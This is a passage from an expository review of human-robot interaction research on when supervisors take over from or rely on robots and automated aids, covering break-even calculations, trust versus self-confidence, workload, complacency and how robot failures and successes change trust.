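| Break-even success probability | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 130/150 ≈ 0.87 |
| Actual success rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average score from relying | +1.25 | +12.5 |
| Better choice on score | Rely | Take over |

The break-even probabilities and average scores are calculations from the published payoffs and success rates, not results that Mangalindan and colleagues report.

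At a hard can, relying on the arm earned 1.25 points more on average than taking over, but supervisors took over in 18.5% of these attempts. Each supervisor had about 20 such attempts and so lost between 4 and 5 points out of an expected 25. If an unprompted takeover had earned 1 point instead of 0, as a takeover did when the arm asked for help, the break-even probability would have been 5/7, or 0.71, and relying would still have been slightly better.

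In the hospital, driving earned 30 points per delivery and sending the robot out earned an average of 12.5. Over 60 deliveries, a person who always drove would have scored 1,800, and a person who always sent the robot would have averaged 750. In the model that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted, people with high trust sent the robot out almost every time and people with low trust did so about half the time. At these rates, people would average about 13 points per delivery at high trust and about 21 at low trust. Higher trust therefore meant lower scores, and even people with low trust relied on the robot far too often to maximize theirs.

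People therefore interrupted a robot arm they should have left alone and sent out a delivery robot they should have driven themselves. The two robots were equally reliable on hard tasks, so neither general distrust of robots nor general overconfidence in them can explain both results.

### Reasons to depart from the score

The participants could have had good reasons for these choices. Most obviously, they didn't know the arm's success rates and had to estimate them from a few attempts. By chance, about a quarter of supervisors would see at least two crashes in the arm's first four attempts at hard cans. Those supervisors would estimate a success rate of 50% or less, which is below the break-even value, and could reasonably take over.

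In the hospital, someone who sent the robot out eight times had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing at least seven successes, which would make relying on it seem right. Ignorance is a weaker excuse later on, because only about one person in ten would still have seen a success rate at or above the break-even value after 30 autonomous deliveries. But each delivery involved a robot with a different name, supposedly from a fleet, so people had some reason to treat earlier robots' results as poor evidence about the current one.

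Supervisors may also have seen signs that a particular attempt would fail. The break-even value in the shelf-picking experiment implies that a takeover is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash on that attempt is above 43%. A supervisor who could spot the riskiest attempts would therefore be right to interrupt them, even if the arm did well enough on average to be left alone. Because the experimenters chose at random which attempts failed, this could have helped only if the arm's early movement revealed the outcome. The supervisors couldn't know that, however, and with a real arm a narrow gap would be a valid warning sign. This reasoning can't justify takeovers in the hospital, where people chose before the robot had moved.

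The score also didn't account for effort. Driving a delivery manually takes time, and participants received $12 whatever they scored, so some may have let the robot deliver so they could finish sooner. Anyone willing to give up 17.5 points to avoid a drive was right to rely on the robot. But effort makes the takeovers at the shelf harder to justify, since people there did extra work to earn fewer points.

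A strong dislike of crashes would explain the takeovers at the shelf. Relying on the arm at a hard can has no expected benefit if the 4-point loss from a crash feels 2.25 times as bad, like losing 9 points. Psychologists often find that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, so a typical supervisor may have been close to indifferent. But the same weighting makes the hospital results more puzzling. If losing 100 points felt like losing 225, people would have needed to value the effort they saved at nearly 49 points a delivery. Explaining both experiments would take some combination of a dislike of losses, which accounts for the takeovers at the shelf, and a dislike of work, which accounts for the hospital results.

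Other evidence suggests that people systematically deviate from choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compares two models for predicting a robot's human partner. In the "noisily rational" model, people usually choose the option with the higher expected payoff and occasionally err at random. The "risk-aware" model accounts for how uncertainty distorts people's choices, and it predicted those choices more accurately. People building a tower of cups with a robot also finished faster when the robot used the risk-aware model. Chen and colleagues used a noisily rational formula, so it may underestimate how strongly people react to a possible loss.

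People may keep better track of the risk of failure than of their score. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), changes in people's trust were not significantly related to the rewards they earned. After successful tasks with a low or medium workload, however, trust rose less when the risk of failure had been higher. This evidence is about trust rather than takeovers.

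### Control over household robots

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk is more directly connected than complexity to how much control people want, and notes that even a simple task, such as organising medicine bottles, can be dangerous. The study surveyed 21 people at an American university, 18 women and 3 men, aged 18 to 34. Participants read about household tasks, rated how severe the consequences could be and how involved they would want to be, and ranked four versions of the same robot: one that was fully autonomous, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one that a hired professional drove remotely, and one that the user drove.

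Yang and colleagues analysed six of the eight tasks, leaving out two that had confused people. Tasks with higher risk ratings generally had higher ratings for desired involvement. The rankings changed too:

- For watering plants and fetching the mail, people preferred the two robots that act by themselves. Among those who stressed in their comments that the risk was low, over 90% put one of these first.
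- For feeding a dog or playing board games with an ill mother, the robot that the user drives was the most common first choice. People disagreed about what came next, with 43% preferring the robot they had taught to the one that a professional drives.
- For making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching prescribed medicine after surgery, people overwhelmingly chose to drive the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot came last.

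The participants rated only the severity of the consequences, so "risk" in this survey doesn't include the probability of failure. The tasks also differ in other ways. Some people wanted a human to control the robot during the board games so that the mother would feel less lonely, which has little to do with the robot making a mistake. The popularity of the robot that learns from demonstrations is also hard to interpret. Only its description offered users a chance to take over if they disliked what it was doing, so its supporters may have wanted autonomy with the option to take over.

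These are stated preferences, mostly from people with no everyday experience with robots. Someone who says they would drive the robot to fetch medicine hasn't had to do it every six hours while recovering from surgery. Several participants gave the robot they would drive a lower rank because they doubted they could control it well. The rankings also don't show when a person would interrupt a robot that was already working.

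### Raising the stakes at the same reliability

The strongest evidence that it matters in its own right how serious a failure would be comes from *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021), an experiment that varied seriousness separately from reliability. In a computer game, 43 people in Germany decided how to move packages. The vehicle was a forklift in a warehouse, a delivery vehicle in a city or a robot carrying a liver to a hospital operating room. For each package, people chose between automatic delivery, which could fail, and manual delivery, which never did. The screen showed the vehicle's past errors and the distance it had covered, which corresponded to a reliability of 60%, 80% or 100%.

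Each person made 108 decisions, covering every combination of reliability, setting, possible harm and source of advice. The experimenters varied the possible harm by placing valuable goods, people, both or neither in the scene. Like the hospital worker in the medicine-delivery experiment, participants chose before anything moved, so the figures describe decisions to delegate a task, not to interrupt one already under way.

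| What a failure could harm | Share of automatic deliveries |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

Average reliability was the same in all four rows, but people used the automation about half as often when it could injure someone as when it could only damage property. In interviews afterwards, they said no amount of money could justify an injury. The game counted injuries separately from profits, so a monetary break-even calculation would leave out what worried them most.

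However, people automated more when the vehicle could damage someone's property than when it could damage only itself. They described property damage as negligible and said they often took more risks in that case, which may explain why it didn't deter them but not why they automated more. The setting made only a small difference, with 56% of deliveries automated in the warehouse, 54% in the city and 52% in the hospital.

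If people multiply the probability of failure by its severity, then severity should matter less as failures become rarer, and not at all when the robot never fails. The results partly fit this. The published averages imply that, with a perfectly reliable vehicle, people automated about 97% of deliveries when nobody could be hurt and about 82% when someone could. At the two lower reliabilities, the figures were about 54% and 18%, so the gap was about 36 percentage points when the vehicle could fail and 15 when its record was perfect. The remaining 15 points may reflect doubt that a perfect record would last, or a dislike of having a machine near people however well it worked.

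People automated far more deliveries when the vehicle was more reliable: 27% at 60% reliability, 45% at 80% and 89% at 100%. The experimenters set the profit for manual delivery alternately 10% above and 10% below the average profit from automation, so a person who cared only about money would have automated about half the deliveries at every level of reliability. At 100% reliability, people often chose automation even when driving manually would certainly have earned more. This suggests that they relied on automation too much, although Liehner and colleagues suggest that the 11% of deliveries still made manually may show too little reliance.

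## The supervisor's skill, workload and attention

A hard task can also be a reason to leave the robot in control, if the supervisor would do even worse. The shelf-picking and medicine-delivery experiments couldn't show this, because their scoring didn't depend on how well people drove. In several experiments where people's own performance counted, they used automation more as the work became harder for them.

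### Trust and self-confidence

The best-known explanation comes from a 1994 paper by John Lee and Neville Moray, who argued that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand, and otherwise work manually. They tested this with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could run the pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. Faults in the plant gave operators reasons to doubt either the automation or their own control. Comparing operators' trust with their self-confidence helped to predict which mode they chose, although individuals differed a great deal.

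If this is right, trust alone should be a poor predictor of whether people rely on a robot. A supervisor who thinks poorly of the robot may still rely on it because they think even less of their own driving. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists three correlations between trust and use from Lee and Moray's work, each based on 18 people. They range from −0.17 to −0.23, so operators who trusted the automation more used it slightly less, if there was any relationship.

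Self-confidence also differs from skill. In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) studied 30 people, most of them learning to fly, who had done equally well at spotting rare signals on a screen. Prinzel split them into two halves by how confident they were at that task. A week later, they did a flight simulation in which they had to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick, manage fuel and watch a set of gauges. They could hand the joystick task to the automation. When the workload was high, 87% of the less confident half did so, compared with none of the more confident half.

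As a result, the confident group rated the busy periods as far more demanding than the other group did. But Prinzel had matched the two groups only on their skill at spotting signals, so the less confident people may have been worse with the joystick, in which case handing that task over was sensible.

Victor Riley, another automation researcher, thought that trust and self-confidence were only part of the explanation, and added workload, skill and risk, among other factors. Workload is roughly how much of a person's mental capacity the work takes up. Even a supervisor who drives well and trusts the robot no more than before has a reason to rely on it when busy, because driving would take them away from something else. But Riley's experiments didn't support this. According to Patton, people didn't use the automation more when the task was harder, and people who were less accurate by hand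 didn't use it more than others. Patton points out that Riley varied many things at once, which makes it hard to see the effect of any one of them.

### When the work gets harder for the person

In three experiments for a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, Patton tried to separate how hard a task is from how hard it seems. In the first, about 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up while also matching package codes. They could switch on an alert for full trucks, which was right 86% of the time. Making the codes look more alike reduced matching accuracy from 93% to 81% and dispatching accuracy from 63% to 57%.

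The students noticed that the work had become more demanding, but they remained about as confident that they could dispatch trucks by themselves. They also switched on the alert about equally often in both conditions, as Lee and Moray's account predicts if neither trust nor self-confidence changes much. The students did worse at the truck task without seeming to realise it, so busy people may not ask for help when they need it.

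The second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people watched ships moving on a screen and had to work out which one was following them. They could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. They used it on 52% of trials with five other ships and 63% with twenty, although it highlighted the right ship 89% of the time with five and 62% with twenty. The evidence for the increase in use is weak, because use did not differ significantly across all four numbers of ships tested. If the increase is real, people used the aid more when it was less accurate, perhaps because they felt their own performance was declining too.

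The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and measured self-confidence at each level of difficulty.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Trust in the aid | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Self-confidence | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Trials with the aid turned on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

With two ships, people trusted the aid about as much as themselves and used it a little less than half the time. With fifteen, their trust had hardly changed, but their self-confidence had fallen by a point and they used the aid far more. Between fifteen and twenty-eight ships, self-confidence stayed the same and use barely rose. This pattern closely matches Lee and Moray's.

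Patton also tried to change how hard fifteen ships seemed without changing the task. Half the participants saw two ships first, to make fifteen look hard, and the rest saw twenty-eight first, to make fifteen look easy. But the two groups rated the difficulty of fifteen ships almost the same, at 3.97 and 4.15, so the experiment can't show whether perceived difficulty has an effect of its own. The thesis abstract nevertheless says that perceived workload influences use. In a statistical model that included all the measures, the number of ships and self-confidence predicted use, but perceived difficulty and perceived workload did not.

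The difference between trust and self-confidence also explains less about individuals than the averages suggest. Its correlation with use of the aid was 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The aid only made suggestions, so someone who turned it on could ignore a bad one, whereas a supervisor who leaves a robot arm alone has to deal with the consequences if it crashes.

*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment in which 54 people each took turns with autonomous software to control a robot arm, stacking ten blocks into a pyramid. The person could take over before any of the software's turns, but lost the reward for that block if they did. People looked directly at the blocks in the easiest of three sessions, relied on two cameras in the next, and worked from inverted camera images in the hardest.

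The inverted pictures made the work harder for people but did not affect the robot, which stacked blocks about seven times as fast as people did in that session. People reported more trust in the robot after the hardest session than after the easiest, and also showed more trust in a dictator game, a standard economic experiment in which one player decides how much to give another.

This fits the idea that people judge a robot partly by comparison with themselves, but the difference in reported trust only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the paper gives no count of takeovers. Within the hardest session, the people whose mental load rose most gained the least trust, so strain by itself doesn't seem to make people trust a robot. The published averages may also come from a smaller group, because they are all multiples of one eleventh, which 54 whole-number ratings would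 not produce.

More trust can also go with less strain. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, had 24 people steer a robot arm along a path while tapping a rhythm from memory. The robot's software contributed either little or none of the steering (0% or 20%) or most of it (60% or 80%). With more help, people found the work less demanding and trusted the robot more, though there was no clear interaction between perceived workload and trust. Neither the tapping nor pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, showed a difference in load, so the help may have mainly changed how the work felt.

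Workload therefore rose with trust in the pyramid task but fell as trust rose in the steering task. In both tasks, people trusted the robot more when it was more useful compared with what they could do alone. This seems to explain the results better than any direct effect of workload on trust.

### Which way difficulty pushes

People relied on the arm less at obstructed cans, yet Patton's participants used their aid more when there were more ships. A small change to the break-even formula shows how both can be reasonable. Suppose the person can also fail, with the same payoffs as the robot: *G* for a success and *L* for a failure. Let *p* be the robot's chance of success, *q* the person's, and *c* the cost of driving, including whatever other work the person has to neglect. Taking over is then worth

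*qG* + (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*,

and relying is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *q* − *c* ÷ (*G* − *L*).

With the payoffs for the can-collecting arm, *G* − *L* is 7. If the arm succeeds 75% of the time and the supervisor would succeed 80% of the time (an invented figure), taking over is worthwhile only if the burden of driving is less than 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 points. A supervisor who drives only slightly better than the arm and has something else to do should therefore let the arm continue.

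Difficulty should reduce reliance when it lowers *p* more than it lowers the right-hand side, as it did at the shelf. It should increase reliance when it mainly lowers *q*, as the inverted camera pictures did, or raises *c*, as a second job does.

Supervisors can only estimate these quantities, and some are easier to estimate than others. A crash at the shelf is obvious, but supervisors may not notice when their own work gets worse. The students who dispatched fewer trucks correctly, for example, stayed just as confident. People will therefore probably react more readily to a robot that has started failing than to a gradual decline in their own performance, and take over too often when both happen at once.

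It may also matter which option requires action. A supervisor at the shelf relied on the arm by doing nothing, whereas Patton's ship-watchers had to switch the aid on. A person too busy to decide would therefore rely on the arm but work without the aid. This makes it risky to predict takeovers from studies of how often people switch something on.

### Stated trust and actual use

Professional operators don't necessarily act on their stated trust either. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, answering communications and monitoring a system. They could automate any of these tasks at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so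 when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70% accurate in half the trials and 90% in the others.

The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation and another, after each trial, about their trust in this system. Neither score predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted a prompt. The automation's accuracy made no significant difference to use either, but the type of task mattered. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, aviators chose to automate resource management 59 times, tracking 51 times, communications 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Resource management and tracking need continual adjustment, so they are presumably the most tiresome to do by hand.

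Aviators rated their workload higher when they accepted a prompt (20.8 on average) than when they didn't (15.9). Using the automation more improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators were still monitoring what they had handed over.

This is good evidence that an aviator's answers on a trust questionnaire poorly predict what they do in a busy cockpit, but weaker evidence that trust has no influence. For a trait measured once in each of 17 people, a correlation would normally have to be about 0.5 to reach statistical significance. Patton averaged the published correlations between trust and use of automation and got only about 0.15, which a study of this size would almost certainly fail to detect. Ranes and colleagues also didn't measure self-confidence, which Lee and Moray would say people weigh against their trust when deciding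 whether to use automation.

A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the differences in use. The hidden states in the shelf-picking and medicine-delivery models may predict takeovers better than a questionnaire does partly because they also reflect the supervisor's self-confidence and workload.

### Supervising a robot while tracking a target

Mangalindan and Srivastava added a second task and kept the same scoring for the can-collecting arm. In each trial, the supervisor had to keep the mouse cursor inside a moving ball on an adjacent screen for a total of five seconds. The tracking score was five seconds divided by the time the supervisor took to do this, as a percentage. A score of at least 75% earned half a point when the ball moved at normal speed and a quarter of a point when it moved slowly.

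Eleven non-engineering college students each did 60 trials, half with easy cans and half with hard ones. The robot arm succeeded with probability 0.96 on easy cans and 0.75 on hard ones, and it asked for help with probability 0.1 on easy cans and 0.3 on hard ones. The students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every trial.

The researchers then fitted an equation for the probability that a supervisor relies on the arm when it tries to collect a can. It uses trust, *T*, and engagement in the tracking task, *E*, which runs from 0 to 10 and is close to a tenth of the tracking score in the previous trial. (A separate equation describes how trust changes from trial to trial.) The probability of reliance is

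1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *aT* + *gE* + *b*.

| | Weight on trust, *a* | Weight on engagement, *g* | Constant, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy can | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3.6 |
| Hard can | 0.20 | 0.40 | −2.7 |

Suppose a supervisor with a trust of 7 faces a hard can. If their engagement is 8, *z* is 1.4 + 3.2 − 2.7 = 1.9, and the probability that they rely on the arm is 0.87. If their engagement is 4, *z* falls to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57. With an easy can, the probability is 0.99 at either level of engagement, because the large constant outweighs the other terms.

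At a hard can, a one-point change in engagement affects reliance twice as much as a one-point change in trust. Trust would have to fall by eight points to reduce reliance as much as that drop in engagement from 8 to 4 does, which is impossible for someone who starts at 7. But the example exaggerates how much attention usually varied, so it doesn't show that attention matters far more than trust. An engagement of 4 means a tracking score of about 40%, and the average scores were 82% with the normal ball and 89% with the slow one. Between those averages, the predicted reliance of a supervisor with a trust of 7 changes only from about 0.88 to 0.91.

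Low engagement also didn't last. In the model, only about a fifth of one trial's engagement carries over to the next. A supervisor whose engagement was 4 would be back above 7 after one trial with the normal ball if the arm worked by itself and the last attempt had gone well.

Taking over may often have caused such low scores. A supervisor can't easily steer the arm and follow the ball at once, and tracking scores fell below 75% whenever someone interrupted the arm. People who interrupt it often would therefore have low tracking scores and be likely to interrupt it again. The equation would link low scores to interruptions even if following the ball had no effect on their decisions. Using the previous trial's score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the same people may take over in both trials.

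Mangalindan and Srivastava also think that people watch the arm more closely after a failure or a takeover, and so track the ball less well. The fitted values support this in three of four comparisons, where tracking scores were lower by the equivalent of 2 to 3 percentage points. In the fourth, when the arm worked by itself and the ball moved at normal speed, people tracked very slightly better after a failure or takeover. If people did become more watchful, the effect on their tracking was small.

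### Choosing to rely or failing to watch

Supervisors took over less often when they also had to follow the ball. Mangalindan and Srivastava report a takeover rate of 9.5% in the two-task shelf-picking experiment and 17.3% in their earlier study without a second task. They don't specify which attempts these rates cover, but both are probably rates at hard cans, because 17.3% is close to the 18.5% takeover rate at hard cans in the shelf-picking experiment and far above the rate for all cans.

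The two rates come from separate studies with different participants, so it's hard to attribute the whole difference to the ball. If 0.095 is the rate at hard cans, it amounts to about 22 takeovers by 11 people, and one or two unusually nervous or relaxed supervisors could change it a lot. Comparing ball speeds within the two-task experiment would be cleaner, because the researchers assigned the speed at random. If a second job reduces takeovers, people should have taken over less with the faster ball, but the published results don't include takeover rates by speed.

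If the second task did reduce takeovers, one supervisor might have seen the obstacle but let the arm continue to avoid losing points by abandoning the ball, while another might have been looking at the ball and never seen the obstacle. Both count as relying on the robot, although only the first decided whether to take over for this can. In between is a supervisor who decides early on that the arm rarely needs watching and stops checking.

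Automation researchers usually call the failure to watch complacency. In an early definition, quoted by Prinzel, Wiener described it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion." In the standard experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person then had to catch. People caught fewer of these when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. The effect appeared after about 20 minutes.

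Having other work to do seems to affect how well people notice automation failures. In an earlier experiment, Thackray and Touchstone had people do a single air-traffic-control task for two hours with an automated aid that failed twice. People reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, and showed no sign of growing complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was because people had only one thing to watch. On this reasoning, a supervisor who also has a ball to follow is much more likely to miss a failing arm than one with nothing else to do.

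Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people were worse at catching rare failures of very reliable automation when the monitoring was more complex. They also found that trust rose with the system's reliability, and that monitoring got worse as trust rose. The finding about complexity suggests that an obstacle at the shelf could have two opposite effects. It gives the supervisor a reason to take over, but it also clutters the scene, which makes it harder to see that the arm is about to hit something. People let more of the robot's misses through in Gabrecht's hard searches, which may be an example of the second effect.

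Busy people may look away from a robot without trusting it any more. Patton describes a study by Zhang and Yang in which a heavier workload made people look less at the automated task but changed neither their trust nor their reliance, and another by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked less even though their trust fell. These people may have run out of attention, so it would be unfair to call them complacent if that means they were too satisfied with the machine. Trust does seem to have some effect on how much people watch. In the eye-movement results that Patton reviewed, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but this rests on two studies, one of which had only six participants.

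Self-confidence may also affect how well people monitor automation. In Prinzel's experiment, the people who refused to hand over the joystick task were also better at catching failures in the automated gauges. The less confident group did worst when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Low self-confidence could therefore lead a supervisor to rely on a robot more and check it less, which is worrying if the robot is less capable than it looks.

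Takeover records can't show whether busy supervisors chose to rely on the arm or missed the obstacles in its path. An experiment could test this by sounding a tone whenever an obstacle blocks the path. If busy supervisors then took over as often as those with nothing else to do, they had probably been missing the obstacles. If they still took over less often, they had probably been choosing to rely on the arm. Eye tracking would also help, although a person can look straight at an obstacle while thinking about the ball.

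Supervisors in this experiment could score well without watching the arm. Relying on it at a hard can earned more on average than taking over, even before counting the tracking points lost in a takeover. With the normal ball, and assuming that a supervisor who relied on the arm would have earned the tracking points, including them lowers the break-even success probability from 0.57 to 0.50. The arm succeeded 75% of the time, so supervisors who were too distracted to take over scored better on average for leaving it alone.

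This depends on the arm staying as good as it was. If its success rate at hard cans fell to 30%, each attempt would lose 1.9 points on average. A supervisor who had chosen to rely on the arm would see the crashes and could start taking over, but one who was watching the ball might keep losing points for some time.

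## How success and failure change trust

A supervisor who has just watched a robot crash is likely to trust it less at the next obstacle. How much trust falls may depend on how hard the task is, since a crash at an easy task suggests a worse robot than a crash at a hard one. Similarly, success at a hard task suggests a better robot than success at an easy one. The shelf-picking experiment appears to show both effects, but it recorded few of the most important events, and other evidence only partly agrees.

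### Easy and hard cans

Mangalindan and colleagues used the record of takeovers to estimate how likely a supervisor's trust is to change after the robot arm succeeds or fails with each kind of can. The table gives these probabilities, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome and change in trust | Easy can | Hard can |
|---|---|---|
| Success: low trust becomes high | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.64 (0.27) |
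| Success: high trust becomes low | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| Failure: high trust becomes low | 0.71 (0.19) | 0.33 (0.07) |
| Failure: low trust becomes high | 0.00 (0.56) | 0.12 (0.30) |

If the results are taken at face value, a distrustful supervisor would not trust the arm more however many unobstructed cans it collected, but would start to trust it about two times in three after it collected a single obstructed can. A trusting supervisor would be about twice as likely to lose trust after a crash at an easy can as after one at a hard can.

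There is a good reason to expect something like this. An outcome is evidence about a robot only if good and bad robots would produce it at different rates. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a good arm collects 99% of easy cans and 90% of hard ones, while a poor arm collects 90% and 40%. A supervisor who starts out thinking the two equally likely can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that the arm is good:

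- after a success at an easy can, 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52
- after a success at a hard can, 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.40) ≈ 0.69
- after a failure at an easy can, 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 0.09
- after a failure at a hard can, 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.60) ≈ 0.14

The easy success changes almost nothing because nearly any arm would have managed it. The argument is weaker for failures. If the poor arm collected 97% of easy cans instead of 90%, the probability of a good arm would be 0.25 after a crash at an easy can, so that crash would lower trust less than a crash at a hard can. An easy failure is strong evidence of a bad robot only if bad robots have many more of them than good robots do, so a sensible supervisor shouldn't lose much trust over a random glitch that could happen to any robot.

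The estimates are imprecise. The arm crashed at easy cans only about 36 times in the whole experiment, or about once per supervisor. Two standard errors below 0.71 is 0.33, the same as the estimate for hard cans. The 0.64 estimate is even less precise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.

The estimate of zero for easy successes looks more precise, but a small error in it would matter a lot because easy successes were by far the most common event. If the true probability were 0.09, one standard error above the estimate, ten easy successes in a row would restore a supervisor's trust 61% of the time. The data therefore don't show whether easy successes never repair trust or repair it slowly.

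Mangalindan and colleagues also coded every takeover as a failure, because they assumed the supervisor had expected the robot to fail. At hard cans, there were about 120 takeovers and 135 crashes. Trusting supervisors rarely took over, so their 0.33 mostly reflects crashes. Distrustful supervisors took over about five times for every crash they saw, so their 0.12 reflects takeovers more than crashes.

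### The two-task experiment

Mangalindan and Srivastava had supervisors rate their trust after every trial, so they could model changes in trust without inferring trust from takeovers. In their equation, a supervisor's trust after a trial is 0.92 times their trust before it, plus an amount that depends on what happened in the trial. The last column of the table applies the equation to a supervisor whose trust before the trial is 7 out of 10.

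| Event | Amount added | Change from a trust of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at an easy can | +0.76 | +0.20 |
| Success at a hard can | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Failure at an easy can | −0.38 | −0.94 |
| Failure at a hard can | −0.43 | −0.99 |
| Takeover | −0.12 | −0.68 |

The two columns differ because the equation first subtracts 8% of the supervisor's current trust, which is 0.56 points when trust is 7. A success raises trust only if it adds more than this. As a result, a failure lowers this supervisor's trust more than four times as much as a success raises it, and they need about four successes to get back to 7. In a study of an automated aid for diagnosing faults, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that failures affected trust more than correct recommendations did.

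Difficulty makes almost no difference in this equation. That result is fairly solid for successes, of which there were about 440, but not for failures, because only about a dozen happened at easy cans. The average ratings after failures even suggest otherwise, at 6.36 for easy cans and 6.68 for hard ones.

Easy successes built as much trust as hard ones in this experiment, but none in the shelf-picking model. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the people measured. The shelf-picking estimates of 0.00 and 0.64 apply only to supervisors with low trust, whereas the two-task equation adds the same amount for everyone, and most of its data came from people who trusted the arm reasonably well.

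The two experiments also measured different things. Even distrustful supervisors almost always left the arm alone at easy cans, so the shelf-picking model could detect a change in trust only from what people did at hard ones. The 0.00 therefore means that the arm's success with an easy can didn't make people more willing to let it try a hard one. They may well have grown more confident about easy cans without changing their behaviour. In the two-task experiment, people rated their trust in the arm as a whole, and an easy success could raise that rating as much as a hard one.

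### From easy tasks to hard ones

If this explanation is right, people trust a robot more with some tasks than with others. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how trust carries over from one task to another. They recruited 32 people and used two settings, a real robot doing household jobs and a self-driving car in virtual reality. In each setting, participants sorted twelve tasks from two categories into easy and hard. The household categories were picking up objects and moving around a room.

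Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks. Next, they watched it either succeed or fail at two tasks of the same category and difficulty. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted it to do those two tasks again, and repeated their trust ratings for the original three.

Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. In the household setting, people's trust in the task they had watched differed on average by 0.28 points from their trust in a task of the same category, but by 1.78 points from their trust in one of the other category. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the robot also correlated much more strongly with trust in tasks like the ones people had watched (0.93 or 0.94) than with trust in tasks of the other category (0.5 to 0.6).

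Trust gained from a success also seemed to carry over better to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people watched the robot succeed at a household task, the gap in trust was 0.5 points for an easier task and 2.0 for a harder one. (Judging by its conclusion, the paper's text swaps these two averages.) In the driving tasks, the gaps were 1.25 for an easier task and 2.43 for a harder one. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

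These gaps are weaker evidence than they appear for Soh and colleagues' conclusion that trust carries over more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. The same asymmetry can appear when no trust carries over at all. Suppose someone's trust starts at 6 for an easy task and 4 for a hard one, and watching a success raises their trust in the watched task to 7 and changes nothing else. The gap between the two tasks is then 3 if they watched the easy task and 1 if they watched the hard one. Soh and colleagues do show that people's trust in unwatched tasks changed, so some trust does carry over.

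Better evidence about failures comes from an older study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on hard ones. In another, it made errors either only on hard trials or on both kinds, and the errors could be misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on hard trials than people whose aid made errors only on hard trials. They also became more willing to report a target and did worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

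"Easy" in that study means easy for the person. Someone who can plainly see a target knows that the aid has missed it, and may conclude that the aid can't find faint ones either. That conclusion is sensible only if the same things are hard for both the person and the machine, and often they aren't. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson therefore suggest telling operators specifically what an aid can't do.

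Together, these studies explain the shelf-picking pattern better than the idea that easy successes are uninformative. Seeing the arm collect an easy can teaches people that it can collect easy cans, which doesn't help them decide what to do at an obstacle, but if it crashes at an easy can, they doubt that it can do anything harder.

### Recovering from failures

If easy successes build trust in easy tasks, they should also repair it after a failure at the same task. They did in the bottle-betting study, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, where 326 people could bet on the robot or on a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it to get a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Watching the robot fail to grip the bottle lowered this score by an average of 3.4 points. But after all participants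 had watched two more attempts, both successful, 95% bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence, without having received any apology or explanation.

The failures had a small lasting effect. People whose first video ended in failure had an average final score of 3.9, compared with 4.6 for the rest. The task was always the same, so the study doesn't show whether these people would have trusted the robot with a harder one.

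How the robot failed seemed to matter too:

| What people saw | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Robot fails to grip the bottle | −3.4 |
| Robot freezes and gives up | −2.5 |
| Robot puts a marker in a mug | −1.7 |
| Robot throws away a stapler | −0.7 |
| Robot throws away a reusable thermos | +0.2 |

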